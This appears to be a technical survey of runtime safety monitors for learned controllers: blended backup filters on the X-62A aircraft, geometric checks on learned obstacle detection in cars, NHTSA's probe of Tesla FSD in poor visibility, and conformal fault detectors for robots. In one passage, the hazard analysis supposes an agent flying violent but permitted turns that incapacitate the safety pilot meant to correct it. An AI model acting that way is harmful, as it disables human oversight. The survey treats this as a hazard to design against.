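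The condition can demand more than the aircraft can do. With *γ* = 0.5, the filter would permit a descent of 100 metres per second at 200 metres above the floor. To keep meeting the condition, the aircraft would have to slow its descent at 50 metres per second squared. If it can manage only 20, it needs 250 metres to stop descending and will go through the floor. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this problem in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*. They simulated a filter that kept an aircraft away from other aircraft and inside a geofence, a virtual boundary in the air. Their guarantee assumes unlimited commands and would be lost if the commands were simply cut off at the aircraft's limits. They instead tuned the filter so that the commands stayed reasonable in simulation.

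### Guardrails: blending in a turn

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe a filter that takes the aircraft's limits into account from the start. Their method, Guardrails, needs a backup manoeuvre that the aircraft can fly. For the X-62A, they chose a level 180-degree turn in whichever direction is shorter. This turns the aircraft away from a geofence without making it climb or descend, so the same manoeuvre works for both geofence and altitude limits.

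Guardrails repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the backup took over immediately. It then calculates a safety value, which in simplified form is

*h*<sub>I</sub> = the smaller of (the least clearance along the predicted path, the safety margin at its end).

The second term checks that the path ends in a state from which the backup can keep the aircraft safe indefinitely, such as a completed turn. The safe set consists of all states in which *h*<sub>I</sub> is zero or more. It is a recoverable region like those of the Simplex architecture, but the computer calculates it in flight, one state at a time, so engineers do not have to map the whole region in advance.

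The safety value determines a blending factor *λ* between 0 and 1:

*λ* = e<sup>−*βh*<sub>I</sub></sup> inside the safe set, and 1 at or beyond its edge,

command = (1 − *λ*) × desired command + *λ* × backup command.

*λ* is almost zero far from any limit, where the pilot or agent has full control, and rises to 1 at the edge of the safe set, where the backup alone flies the aircraft. The designer chooses *β*, which determines how suddenly control shifts to the backup.

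Guardrails uses a simpler calculation than an optimisation-based filter that works from the same predicted paths. It needs only the value of *h*<sub>I</sub>, while the filter must also compute how *h*<sub>I</sub> would change with each part of the aircraft's state, which takes a lot of computation when the model has many variables. The Guardrails model of the X-62A had eight variables: three for position, three for orientation, and one each for roll rate and load factor.

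An average of two commands can be worse than either. If the agent turns right to escape a geofence and the backup turns left, an equal blend flies straight at the fence. Guardrails does not need every blend to be safe, because the blend changes as the aircraft flies on. The predicted left turn passes closer to the fence, so *h*<sub>I</sub> falls and *λ* rises until the left turn takes over. Singletary and colleagues prove that the aircraft cannot leave the safe set if it behaves as the model predicts.

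### Descending towards an altitude floor

Suppose an aircraft is banked and descending at 100 metres per second towards an altitude floor, and that its backup rolls level and pulls up, as ground collision avoidance does. Rolling level takes 1 second, during which the aircraft loses 100 metres. It then slows its descent at 30 metres per second squared and loses another

100² ÷ (2 × 30) ≈ 167 metres

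before it stops descending. The whole recovery takes about 267 metres, so it has to begin at least that far above the floor. At a height of 350 metres above the floor, *h*<sub>I</sub> is 83 metres, the clearance that would be left at the lowest point of the recovery.

A switching system with perfect information could pass the agent's commands through unchanged until 267 metres and then take over completely. A blended filter starts to intervene earlier. The table shows the backup's share of the command for two values of *β*, with the descent rate unchanged.

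| Height above floor | Clearance left after recovery | Backup's share, *β* = 0.01 per metre | Backup's share, *β* = 0.05 per metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 733 m | 0.1% | 0% |
| 500 m | 233 m | 10% | 0% |
| 350 m | 83 m | 43% | 2% |
| 300 m | 33 m | 72% | 19% |
| 267 m | 0 m | 100% | 100% |

With the lower value, the takeover is smooth but interrupts an agent that might have pulled up by itself. With the higher value, the agent keeps control for longer, and the takeover then happens within about 80 metres, or less than a second at this rate of descent.

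The agent also regains control as the danger decreases. If the blended command has slowed the descent to 50 metres per second, recovery needs only about 92 metres. At 300 metres above the floor, that leaves 208 metres of clearance after recovery, and with *β* = 0.01 the backup's share falls from 72% to about 12%.

All these figures depend on the model. If rolling level takes 2 seconds instead of 1, recovery needs 367 metres, and an aircraft that begins recovering 267 metres above the floor goes 100 metres below it.

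### Fourteen test points with a human at the controls

Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on the X-62A in September 2024, in 14 test points over five flights. A human pilot supplied all the commands and deliberately tried to break the limits, which is a harder test than waiting for accidental mistakes. The tests show how the filter handles unsafe commands, but they are not direct evidence of how it would work with a neural network.

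In the load factor test, the limits were 0.2 and 4 g, and the pilot pulled hard on the stick, commanding far more than 4 g. Guardrails cut the command off at the limit. The measured load factor still exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g because the aircraft responds to commands in a more complicated way than the model assumes. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding an extra margin or using a better model.

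The altitude test had a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and then to descend through the floor, but the aircraft stayed within both limits. The paper plots the altitude but does not give the smallest clearance as a number. The pilot always kept some control, because *λ* never reached 1. When the pilot turned away from a limit, *λ* fell quickly.

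Enforcing a geofence was harder, because Guardrails had to coordinate roll and load factor. The aircraft first flew straight at the fence, and the filter banked it until it was flying alongside. For about 25 seconds the pilot then commanded hard rolls towards the fence, and the filter, with *λ* close to 1, cancelled most of them. In a later test with all three kinds of limit, the aircraft banked to 75 degrees. A level turn at that angle takes about 3.9 g, just under the 4 g limit. The longest test lasted ten minutes and included repeated attempts to cross the fence and the floor. The aircraft crossed neither, although the load factor again briefly exceeded its limit.

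Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes. Even if the test points had been a random sample of dangerous situations, 14 successes out of 14 would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 19%.

The flights also revealed weaknesses. Guardrails began to act relatively far above the altitude floor, as a gentle blend does in the table, and this used up much of the room for manoeuvre in a band only 4,000 feet (about 1,200 metres) deep. The aircraft also bounced gently up and down near the altitude limits, because the backup pushed it away from the limit, *λ* fell, and the pilot pushed it back. A sharper blend would reduce the bouncing but give the pilot less control near the limit, which the team preferred to preserve.

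Another weakness is that the model leaves out airspeed. Guardrails did not control it, and the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests. A slower aircraft cannot pull as many g, so a backup turn that was possible at the start may not be possible later. To prevent this, Singletary and colleagues propose limiting pitch and the angle of the wings to the air.

A neural network could react to the filter differently from the human pilot, who knew the filter was there and could feel it acting. If a network had been trained without the filter, the aircraft would not respond to its commands as it had in training when the filter acted, and the network might then issue stranger commands. Hobbs and colleagues suggest including runtime assurance in training. That would make the filter's behaviour familiar, but a network that trains only on corrected commands may come to depend on the correction, as Phan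 and colleagues found with their simulated pole.

In April 2026 the Test Pilot School came closer to carrying out the missing test. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) reports that the HAVE HOLIDAYS programme used the X-62A to try out enhanced safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users. The article gives no results for the rules.

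### One bad position report

Hobbs and colleagues wrote their hazard analysis before any neural network had flown the X-62A. They examined a hypothetical test, Have Leash, in which a network would fly an aircraft into formation behind a crewed leader. A filter would prevent collisions and enforce a geofence, the safety trips would enforce the flight envelope, and a safety pilot would watch. The team asked what would happen if each signal between these parts was wrong, missing, early or late.

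The network, the filter, the envelope monitor and the cockpit displays all use the same position and motion data from the aircraft's sensors. A single error can therefore defeat three protections that look separate on a diagram. If a navigation error places the leader 100 metres farther ahead than it really is, the network flies towards the wrong point and the filter calculates that the two aircraft are safely apart. The envelope monitor detects no fault because the speed and load are normal.

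Hobbs and colleagues list other shared causes, including the loss of GPS, a break in communications and a malicious takeover. Mismatched units are another, as when one program sends a speed in feet per second and the next reads it as knots. Timing can also cause problems, so they require the parts to stay synchronised, for example by using the same clock. This would prevent disagreements about when a measurement was made, but an error in the clock would affect every part that used it.

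Some of their requirements would contain such faults. The filter should reject reports that are implausible given recent ones, and the selector that chooses between the agent and the pilot should default to the pilot if it receives no signal. Plausibility checks work well against a position that jumps by a kilometre but poorly against one that drifts slowly, because each new report is close to the last.

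The only independent check in the analysis is the view from the cockpit, where the pilot can see that the leader is closer than the instruments indicate. The plan therefore allowed flights only in daylight and good visibility, and required the pilot to intervene after losing sight of the leader for too long.

The pilot can also become distracted, overloaded, disoriented or unconscious. The network may be the cause. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a controller could stay within every limit and still put the pilot under enough physical stress to slow their reactions. A series of violent but permitted turns could be a mistake by the agent and also disable the person meant to correct it.

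### How much depended on the safety pilot

According to Kohler, the safety pilots never had to use their switch to disengage an agent during the 2023 dogfights, which is good evidence that the agents flew acceptably in those engagements. The lack of switch use doesn't show how often the safety trips disengaged an agent during the 21 flights, because a trip gives the aircraft to the pilot without anyone touching the switch. Counting trips and near approaches to the limits would better measure how much the agents relied on their protections.

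The pilot was important even when not intervening, because a safety trip can stabilise the aircraft but does not land it or choose where to go next. An F-16 cannot stop in the air, so it needs a fail-operational backup, which on the X-62A is the pilot. The restricted envelope is kept small partly to give the pilot time to recover the aircraft. In the Have Leash plan, the pilot flew to the test area, controlled the aircraft between test points and watched for dangers that the filter did not account for, such as turbulent air behind the lead aircraft.

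When two aircraft are about a second apart, the pilot has hardly any time to recognise a mistake and act. Safety in the nose-to-nose passes must therefore have depended largely on the agent's own behaviour, the planned separation and the other pilot's ability to turn away.

An uncrewed aircraft with the same safety trips would need another controller to take over after a trip, perhaps one that climbs to a safe height, circles and then flies home. It would also need to replace the pilot's view from the cockpit with a second way of detecting other aircraft and terrain, one that does not fail whenever the first does. With nobody on board, its operators might accept a higher risk over empty land. The programmes have not yet removed the pilot. In July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced that an agent was flying an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet, still under human supervision.

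## Missed obstacles: checking learned perception with a simpler detector

A driverless car has no safety pilot to watch for obstacles that its detector misses, so it needs a second detector to check the first. A Simplex backup controller cannot provide this check because it uses the same list of obstacles as the primary controller. If that list omits a stopped truck, the backup would not brake for the truck even if it took over.

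### The least a car needs to detect

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, designed a safety layer for this fault. They reviewed four fatal crashes of cars under automated control with public investigation reports. In three of them, the software failed to detect a truck, a semi-trailer or a crash attenuator (a cushion in front of a barrier) in the car's path. In the fourth, it kept reclassifying a pedestrian and ended up ignoring them.

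A car needs much less information to avoid a collision than to drive well. It needs only the obstacle's distance and the line on the road beyond which the car would hit it. It doesn't need to classify the obstacle, because it must avoid a truck and a wall alike. The car loses some time if the detector underestimates the distance, but it may brake too late if the detector overestimates it, so engineers need a firm limit on how large an overestimate can be.

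A detector based on plain geometry can meet these requirements. The safety layer uses a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances with a rotating column of beams. On flat ground, each beam lands farther out than the one below it, and a line between neighbouring points is level. When a beam hits a truck, the line from the last ground point to the point on the truck slopes upwards. The detector marks a point as an obstacle if the slope changes by more than 10 degrees.

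If two neighbouring beams hit a vertical surface, the detector cannot miss it. The slope is 0 degrees on the ground and 90 degrees between the two points on the surface. It changes by 90 degrees in two steps, so it must change by at least 45 degrees in one of them. If only one beam hits the surface, detection depends on the slope from the ground to that point.

The beams spread out with distance, so an obstacle has to be taller to be sure of catching them. Bansal and colleagues summarise this in a detectability bound,

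*y* ≥ *kx* + *c*,

where *y* is the obstacle's height, *x* is its distance, and *k* and *c* depend on the lidar and how high it is mounted. The detector must find every obstacle that meets the condition, and it may or may not find the others. The bound also requires clear air, at least one beam on the ground in front of the obstacle, and enough width for a beam to hit. For one lidar with a range of 75 metres, that width is 17 centimetres at full range. Nobody can derive such a bound for a neural network that has learned to detect obstacles from examples.

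### From the bound to a safe speed

The bound gives the distance at which the car is certain to detect an obstacle of a given height, and the car must be able to stop within that distance. The highest safe speed is therefore

*v* = √((*bL*)² + 2*bD*) − *bL*,

where *b* is the braking deceleration, *L* is the delay before the brakes engage and *D* is the distance available for stopping. In the simulations, the obstacle was the back of a saloon car, 0.75 metres high. With braking at 7.5 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.01 seconds, the safe speed was 17.7 metres per second, or 64 kilometres per hour. That corresponds to a stopping distance of about 21 metres, although the lidar's range was 100.

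The delay of 0.01 seconds is close to the average computing time that Bansal and colleagues measured. Their worst times were about 0.038 seconds for the detector and 0.010 seconds for the programs that check for faults, which together would lower the safe speed to 17.4 metres per second. The difference is small, but a guarantee has to cover the worst case. It also has to include the wait for the next scan, and with a wait of half a second the safe speed would be about 14.4 metres per second.

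Haze and fog absorb and scatter the laser light. The researchers' rule of thumb is that haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. The table applies the formula to the simulated car, with their 10-centimetre safety margin.

| Air | Lidar range | Distance at which detection is certain | Safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100 m | 21 m | 17.7 m/s |
| Haze | 10 m | 10 m | 12.1 m/s |
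| Dense fog | 1 m | 1 m | 3.6 m/s |

A car that followed this table would degrade gracefully by slowing down as its range shrank. But it would first have to measure that range, which Bansal and colleagues leave to other work. Fog can also send back false echoes, which the bound does not cover.

### The emergency stop

The safety layer runs alongside the car's normal driving software, which in the tests was Baidu's Apollo. Whenever either list of obstacles changes, the safety layer compares them. It then calculates, for each obstacle Apollo missed, whether the obstacle and the car could collide before the car can stop. If so, the safety layer brakes.

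The safety layer releases the brakes as soon as Apollo also detects the obstacle, even if the car then hits it. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps into the road. Hitting the deer may be better than hitting another vehicle, but the safety layer cannot compare the two. The guarantee therefore covers missed obstacles but not bad decisions about detected ones.

The researchers tested the geometric detector on recordings from the robotaxi company Waymo. In 16 clear-weather scenes, the labels included 7,565 obstacles that posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 of these as detected and flagged the other 163 as possible misses. After inspecting the 163 by hand, the team attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and ten to a vehicle that the detector had split into separate boxes, which left no real misses. However, the same vehicle can appear in many successive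 scans, so the sample contains far fewer than 7,565 different obstacles.

They also ran 2,400 simulations of a car approaching a stopped vehicle, deleting the vehicle from Apollo's output in a third of them. At starting speeds below 17.7 metres per second, the protected car collided only when it started too close for even immediate full braking to prevent a collision. At higher speeds, it collided more often than a car that braked fully from the start.

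### Letting information flow both ways

Perception Simplex can only brake, and its detector has no information about lanes. If the learned layer misses a vehicle parked safely beside the lane, the safety layer may stop the car for it. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) adds two links between the safety layer and the learned layer to reduce such stops.

The first link sends information to the learned layer. When the learned layer proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer sends back the constraint that the action would break, such as the position of the missed obstacle, and requests a new plan instead of braking immediately. The car follows the new plan if it passes the safety check and brakes otherwise. This link is easy to justify because the safety layer still checks every action.

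The second link is riskier because the safety layer uses the output of a neural network, the position of the lane markings. The safety layer brakes for a missed obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores anything farther away. Safety standards normally forbid a verified component from relying on an unverified one, so Bansal and colleagues work out when the safety layer can rely on the network without losing the guarantee against missed obstacles.

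They draw the car's software as a graph without loops, in which each node is a function, such as lane detection or planning. An arrow from one function to another means the second depends on the first, and each arrow has a probability that a fault will pass along it.

The safety layer may use a function only if no path of arrows connects that function to the guarded obstacle detector in either direction. Bansal and colleagues say lane detection meets this condition. They exclude functions upstream of the detector, such as the program that prepares the sensor data, because one fault there could corrupt both the learned detector and its check. They also exclude downstream functions, such as the planner, because an arrow from one of these to the safety layer would create a loop that their analysis does not cover.

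### What happens when both learned functions fail

The guarantee applies when the learned obstacle detector fails and lane detection works. To see what happens outside it, let *f*₁ be the probability that a lane-detection fault leads to a wrong driving command, *f*₂ the same probability for an obstacle-detection fault, and *f*₃ the probability that a lane-detection fault corrupts the safety layer. If both functions have failed, the probability of a wrong command is

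- *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ for the learned software alone,
- *f*₁ for Perception Simplex,
- *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ for Synergistic Simplex.

Suppose *f*₁ = 0.5, *f*₂ = 0.8 and *f*₃ = 0.3.

| What has failed | Learned software alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle detection only | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Lane detection only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

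The extra 0.12 for Synergistic Simplex comes from cases where the lane fault would be harmless by itself but makes the safety layer treat an obstacle in the car's path as if it were in the next lane.

This matters more when the two functions fail together more often. If each fails once in 1,000 cases and a tenth of those failures are shared, the learned software alone gives a wrong command about 1,260 times in a million. Perception Simplex reduces this to 500 and Synergistic Simplex to 512, a small increase in return for fewer unnecessary stops. If the two functions always failed together, the figures would be 500 and 620. If every lane fault corrupted the safety layer (*f*₃ = 1), Synergistic Simplex would give no protection in the cases where both functions had failed.

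### Sixty simulated drives and a separate test of replanning

Bansal and colleagues tested the lane link in the CARLA driving simulator, with an end-to-end network called TransFuser++ driving. They imitated a missed obstacle by recording the network's commands on an empty road and replaying them with an obstacle present. Each of three versions drove ten times with the obstacle in its lane and ten times with it beside the lane, in daylight and without other traffic.

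| Version | Obstacle in lane: collisions | Obstacle in lane: routes completed | Obstacle beside lane: collisions | Obstacle beside lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane link only | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

With the obstacle in the lane, both protected versions stopped every time, which ended the test. With the obstacle beside the lane, completion rose from 10% to 70%. If the two designs were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance only about one time in 50. But all ten runs used nearly the same scene, so they reveal little about how often either design would stop on real roads. The runs that Synergistic Simplex finished took an average of 15.1 seconds, compared with 10.5 seconds for the unprotected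 driver, which exceeded the safe speed.

TransFuser++ cannot accept a constraint and replan, so the researchers tested the other link in a different simulator, nuPlan, with a planner that can. The car completed 29 of 39 runs (74%) in which perception missed an obstacle in its lane. It succeeded when the planner began to change lanes before the car reached the braking zone. The two links have not yet worked together in one car.

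### Can two outputs of one network be independent?

TransFuser++ produces both the lane markings and the list of obstacles from the same camera and lidar data. Bansal and colleagues count the two outputs as independent because neither is an input to the other. Their definition of independence rules out only directed paths between the two functions, not a common cause.

The diagram can show the network's shared early layers as a separate node, with one arrow to obstacle detection and another to lane detection. The shared layers are then upstream of the guarded detector, so the safety layer is not allowed to use them directly. But it does use the lane output, which can carry the same fault. For example, if low sun washes out the camera image, the network could miss a white truck and misplace the lane markings at the same time.

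The theorem is still correct, since it guarantees safety only when lane detection works. But it is unclear how often lane detection works when obstacle detection fails. Engineers could measure this by running the network on a million labelled images. If each output were wrong in 1,000 images and the failures were independent, both would be wrong in about one image. If both were wrong in a few hundred, the failures would not be independent. The CARLA experiments could not test for independence, because the researchers injected only missed obstacles and assumed that lane detection was correct.

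Bansal and colleagues defend the assumption by comparing lane detection to brakes. They argue that every Simplex design relies on working brakes, and that a car that misjudges its lane is in danger anyway. The comparison is only partly convincing. Worn markings at a roadworks might make a car drift half a metre without hitting anything, but if the safety layer uses the same wrong lane positions, it may also fail to brake for a stopped truck. A separate source of lane positions, such as a stored map combined with satellite positioning, would have faults of its own but would be less likely to fail because of the same glare.

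Both designs also assume that obstacles stand still. The simulated car needs about 2.4 seconds to stop from 17.7 metres per second. In that time an oncoming cyclist at 5 metres per second covers 12 metres, so detecting the cyclist 21 metres away is too late. The guarantee also doesn't cover a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. It does cover vehicles moving away from the car, which makes it more useful on motorways where a barrier separates opposing traffic.

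The third assumption is that the sensors work. The safety detector depends on lidar, and TransFuser++ partly does too. If the lidar kept sending an old scan of an empty road, the safety layer would have no evidence of the obstacle either. Comparing the two detectors protects against mistakes in interpreting the data, but the car needs separate checks on the data itself.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

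A car that relies only on cameras has no second type of sensor to compare them with, so its software must detect from the images alone when they are too poor to drive by. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a camera-only system that drives the car while a human supervises and must take over when necessary. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation of FSD in October 2024 after reports of four crashes in poor visibility.

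NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports findings from the first stage of the agency's investigation. The investigation has identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In mid-2021 Tesla began replacing cameras and radar with cameras alone, and it added software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software either failed to detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. NHTSA found further crashes in Tesla's records in which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

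An alert is useful only if it gives the driver enough time to respond. At 30 metres per second, a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react travels 75 metres before braking, then another 60 metres while braking at 7.5 metres per second squared. The alert must therefore come at least 135 metres before the obstacle, or 4.5 seconds at that speed. With only one second of warning, the car would hit the obstacle before the driver began to brake.

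Tesla started work on an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened in November 2023. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla has also announced a technique called direct photon counting, which it says eliminates the effect of glare on the cameras.

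In July NHTSA sent Tesla a list of detailed questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asked how long the software takes to recognise an obstruction, alert the driver and disengage, and whether the car slows down first. It also requested everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone. Radar would help in fog and glare, but a second sensor is not a complete solution, since the lidar lost range in haze.

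Several of NHTSA's questions are about two monitors called Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. The agency wants the size of their training sets, the number of examples with fog, glare or dust, and counts of missed detections and false alarms. Judging by these requests, the monitors appear to be learned components themselves, so they could fail on unfamiliar kinds of glare just as the obstacle detector does. NHTSA has also asked what Tesla changed after April 2023 to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and how much those changes increased missed detections.

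The driver is the fallback, so how the system alerts the driver also matters. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA has asked why. A driver watching the road may not notice a silent message on a screen. The agency has also asked whether public statements such as Elon Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" are accurate. Drivers who take that literally have less reason to be ready to intervene in fog.

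NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) reports that the investigation now covers 3.2 million vehicles and that the agency must complete this stage before it can seek a recall. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. By early December 2026, NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor an end to the investigation.

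Nine crashes are too few to show whether FSD is more dangerous than a human driver in poor visibility, and NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA has asked for the monthly distance driven with FSD and by people, which would allow it to compare overall crash rates. A fair comparison would also need the distance driven in glare, fog and dust, which a monitor cannot measure reliably if it fails to detect those conditions.

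## Learned fault detectors on an underwater vehicle and on robot arms

A monitor trained on data can fail on unfamiliar inputs, just like the component it checks. In *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components*, Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues (2021) added a second monitor to check the first. On a simulated underwater vehicle, a neural network diagnosed weak thrusters and the second monitor assessed whether each diagnosis was reliable. The software then adjusted the other thrusters so that the vehicle could continue its mission.

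### Diagnosing a weak thruster

The vehicle was a BlueROV2, which has six thrusters. Two move it up and down, and the other four, mounted at 45 degrees, drive and turn it horizontally. If one of these four weakens, the vehicle veers off course, but reducing the power of the thruster paired with the weak one restores the balance.

Once a second, the network received 13 numbers: the command sent to each thruster, the speed at which each was turning, and the requested change of heading. It then chose one of 22 diagnoses: a healthy vehicle, a fault in a vertical thruster, or one of 20 combinations of a horizontal thruster and a level of damage. If a damaged horizontal thruster kept between 50% and 90% of its efficiency, the software reduced its partner to about the same level. Below 50%, it switched off both, which halved the horizontal thrust. It did not rebalance the vertical thrusters, because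 weakening the second one might have left the vehicle unable to surface.

The second monitor checked whether a reading resembled earlier examples of the diagnosed fault. Another neural network mapped each reading to a point in a space where training had placed examples of the same fault close together. The monitor compared the point's distance from the centre of the diagnosed fault with its distance from the nearest other centre. The credibility of the diagnosis is the fraction of readings in a calibration set that fit at least as poorly by this comparison. If only 20 of 1,000 calibration readings fit that poorly, the credibility is 0.02 and the diagnosis is doubtful.

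Stojcsics and colleagues trained the system on data from 349 simulated runs. They then ran 60 test missions, three for each of the 20 horizontal faults, with and without the fault handling. The test missions had sharper turns than the training runs, and the network's accuracy fell from about 93% to 84%. Based on the reported figures, the second monitor accepted 98% of the correct diagnoses and rejected about 70% of the wrong ones, so about 5.5% of the accepted diagnoses were wrong, compared with 16% of all diagnoses. Filtering by the network's probabilities worked much less well, since a rule that required a probability of 99% discarded nearly four-fifths of the correct diagnoses.

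Without fault handling, the vehicle failed to finish 27 of the 60 missions. With it, the vehicle failed to finish only the six missions with a severe fault in a rear thruster. The software took an average of 2.4 seconds to respond. The average distance from the planned path fell from 5.75 metres to 1.63, but the second figure excludes the two rear faults that the vehicle could not overcome. Including them raises it to about 2 metres.

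The weakest part of the design is its response to a rejected diagnosis, because the software then treats the vehicle as healthy. If a net tangled two thrusters at once, which the training data did not cover, a good monitor would reject every diagnosis and the vehicle would carry on unchanged. The vehicle handled doubtful sonar images more cautiously. It slowed to its minimum speed when the images stopped resembling the training data, and if they differed even more, it stopped using them to estimate the position of the pipeline it was following. All 60 test missions included a fault, so they do not show how often the system would switch off a working thruster on a fault-free mission.

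Later work relies less on a trained classifier. *Fault Diagnosis for Underwater Vehicles using Moving Horizon Estimation and Gaussian Processes* (2026) compares the vehicle's motion with a physical model and uses a learned model only for the forces the physical one leaves out. In experiments with a vehicle steered by joystick, the method identified the complete loss of either of two thrusters and estimated how much thrust remained. It assumes that only one thruster fails at a time. *AquaChat++* (2025) disabled up to three of a BlueROV2's thrusters. The vehicle followed its path accurately with one lost, but in more severe cases its heading control was too poor to inspect fish-farm nets reliably. *ROSA* uses a written knowledge base that links events such as thruster failure and murky water to changes in the vehicle's behaviour. The 2021 study's results all come from simulation, although *BlueROV2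 Autonomy*, a software package from the same Vanderbilt University group, is also meant to run on the real vehicle.

### How conformal prediction sets an alarm threshold

The credibility score comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that compares a new case with a calibration set of earlier ones. Detectors for robot arms use the same method to decide how high a score must be to trigger an alarm. Suppose a detector gives an arm a score that rises when something looks abnormal, and the highest scores in nine successful runs were

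0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.21, 0.24, 0.26, 0.31, 0.38 and 0.55.

1. The designer chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate, here 20% of successful runs.
2. The designer multiplies the remaining 80% by the number of runs plus one, which gives 0.8 × 10 = 8.
3. The eighth-smallest score, 0.38, becomes the threshold.
4. The detector raises an alarm whenever the score in a later run exceeds 0.38.

If the new run is successful and takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth when compared with the nine old ones. It exceeds 0.38 only if it ranks first or second, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 20%. This holds for any detector and any distribution of scores.

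The size of the calibration set limits the guarantee. With nine runs, the strictest useful threshold is the highest score, 0.55, which guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 10%. A guarantee of 5% needs at least 19 runs. The guarantee is also an average over the calibration sets the designer might have collected. With nine runs and a 20% target, about one set in five would produce a threshold with an actual false-alarm rate above 30%.

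The method also does not guarantee how many failures the detector will catch. A detector that produced random scores would meet the same limit on false alarms. The method is calibrated on successful runs, and a failure can look much like one.

A single threshold is often too crude, because a score that is normal while the gripper closes on a cup may indicate a fault while the arm moves through empty space. Functional conformal prediction therefore sets a threshold for each moment of the task by adding a margin to the average score at that moment. The margin is wide enough that most successful runs stay below the threshold throughout.

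The guarantee weakens when conditions change, because new successful runs are no longer equally likely to fall at any rank among the old ones. If dimmer light added 0.15 to every score in the example, five of the same nine successful runs would exceed 0.38, and the false-alarm rate would rise from a nominal 20% to more than 50%. A change that lowered the scores would reduce false alarms but make failures harder to detect.

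Stojcsics and colleagues shuffled the one-second readings from all 349 runs before splitting them into training and calibration sets. Two readings taken a second apart in the same run could therefore end up one in each set, so the calibration readings probably resembled the training data more closely than readings from a new mission would.

### Inconsistent actions and lack of progress

Software can compare a thruster's speed with its command, but it has no such reference for a learned policy's actions. Detectors for robot arms instead monitor signals that tend to accompany failure.

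Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, built Sentinel, a detector with one part for erratic failures and another for smooth movements that do not accomplish the task. Many policies plan several actions ahead, carry out the first few and then plan again, so the old and new plans overlap in time. The first part of Sentinel checks whether the plans agree where they overlap. If the old plan would take the arm to the left of an obstacle and the new one to the right, the policy is behaving inconsistently.

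These policies choose partly at random among several good ways to do a task, so a difference between two plans is weak evidence of a fault. Sentinel therefore samples many plans at each step and measures how far the whole set has shifted since the previous step. It adds up these shifts during the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold calibrated on successful runs.

The second part sends a video of the run so far to a large vision-language model, such as GPT-4o, with a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. The model judges whether the robot is making progress. Video is essential, because in one test GPT-4o received only a single image and classified every run as a failure, including the successful ones.

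Neither part needs examples of failure. Agia and colleagues calibrated the thresholds for each simulated task on 50 successful runs. The table gives the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs with a false alarm. In Close Box, two simulated mobile arms close the lid of a box, and in Push Chair, a real mobile robot pushes a chair.

| Test | Consistency check: detected / false alarms | Video check: detected / false alarms | Both: detected / false alarms |
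|---|---|---|---|
| Close Box, erratic failures | 99% / 6% | 77% / 9% | 100% / 13% |
| Push Chair, real robot | 80% / 10% | 90% / 0% | 100% / 10% |

The consistency check did much worse when the simulated robots failed smoothly, detecting only 44% of those failures. Adding the video check raised this to 93% but also raised the false-alarm rate by 7 percentage points. The test on the real robot had only ten failures and ten successes, so detecting all ten failures is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 74%. The team also calibrated the real robot's threshold on just ten successful runs. They aimed for a false-alarm rate of 5%, but ten runs cannot guarantee a rate below 1 in 11, or about 9%.

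### Unusual inputs and internal features

Another approach is to measure how much the robot's observations differ from those in successful runs. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, compared several such measures in a system called FAIL-Detect. The best one used a network trained to convert observations from successful runs into random noise. The network's output is usually larger for unfamiliar observations, so its size serves as the score.

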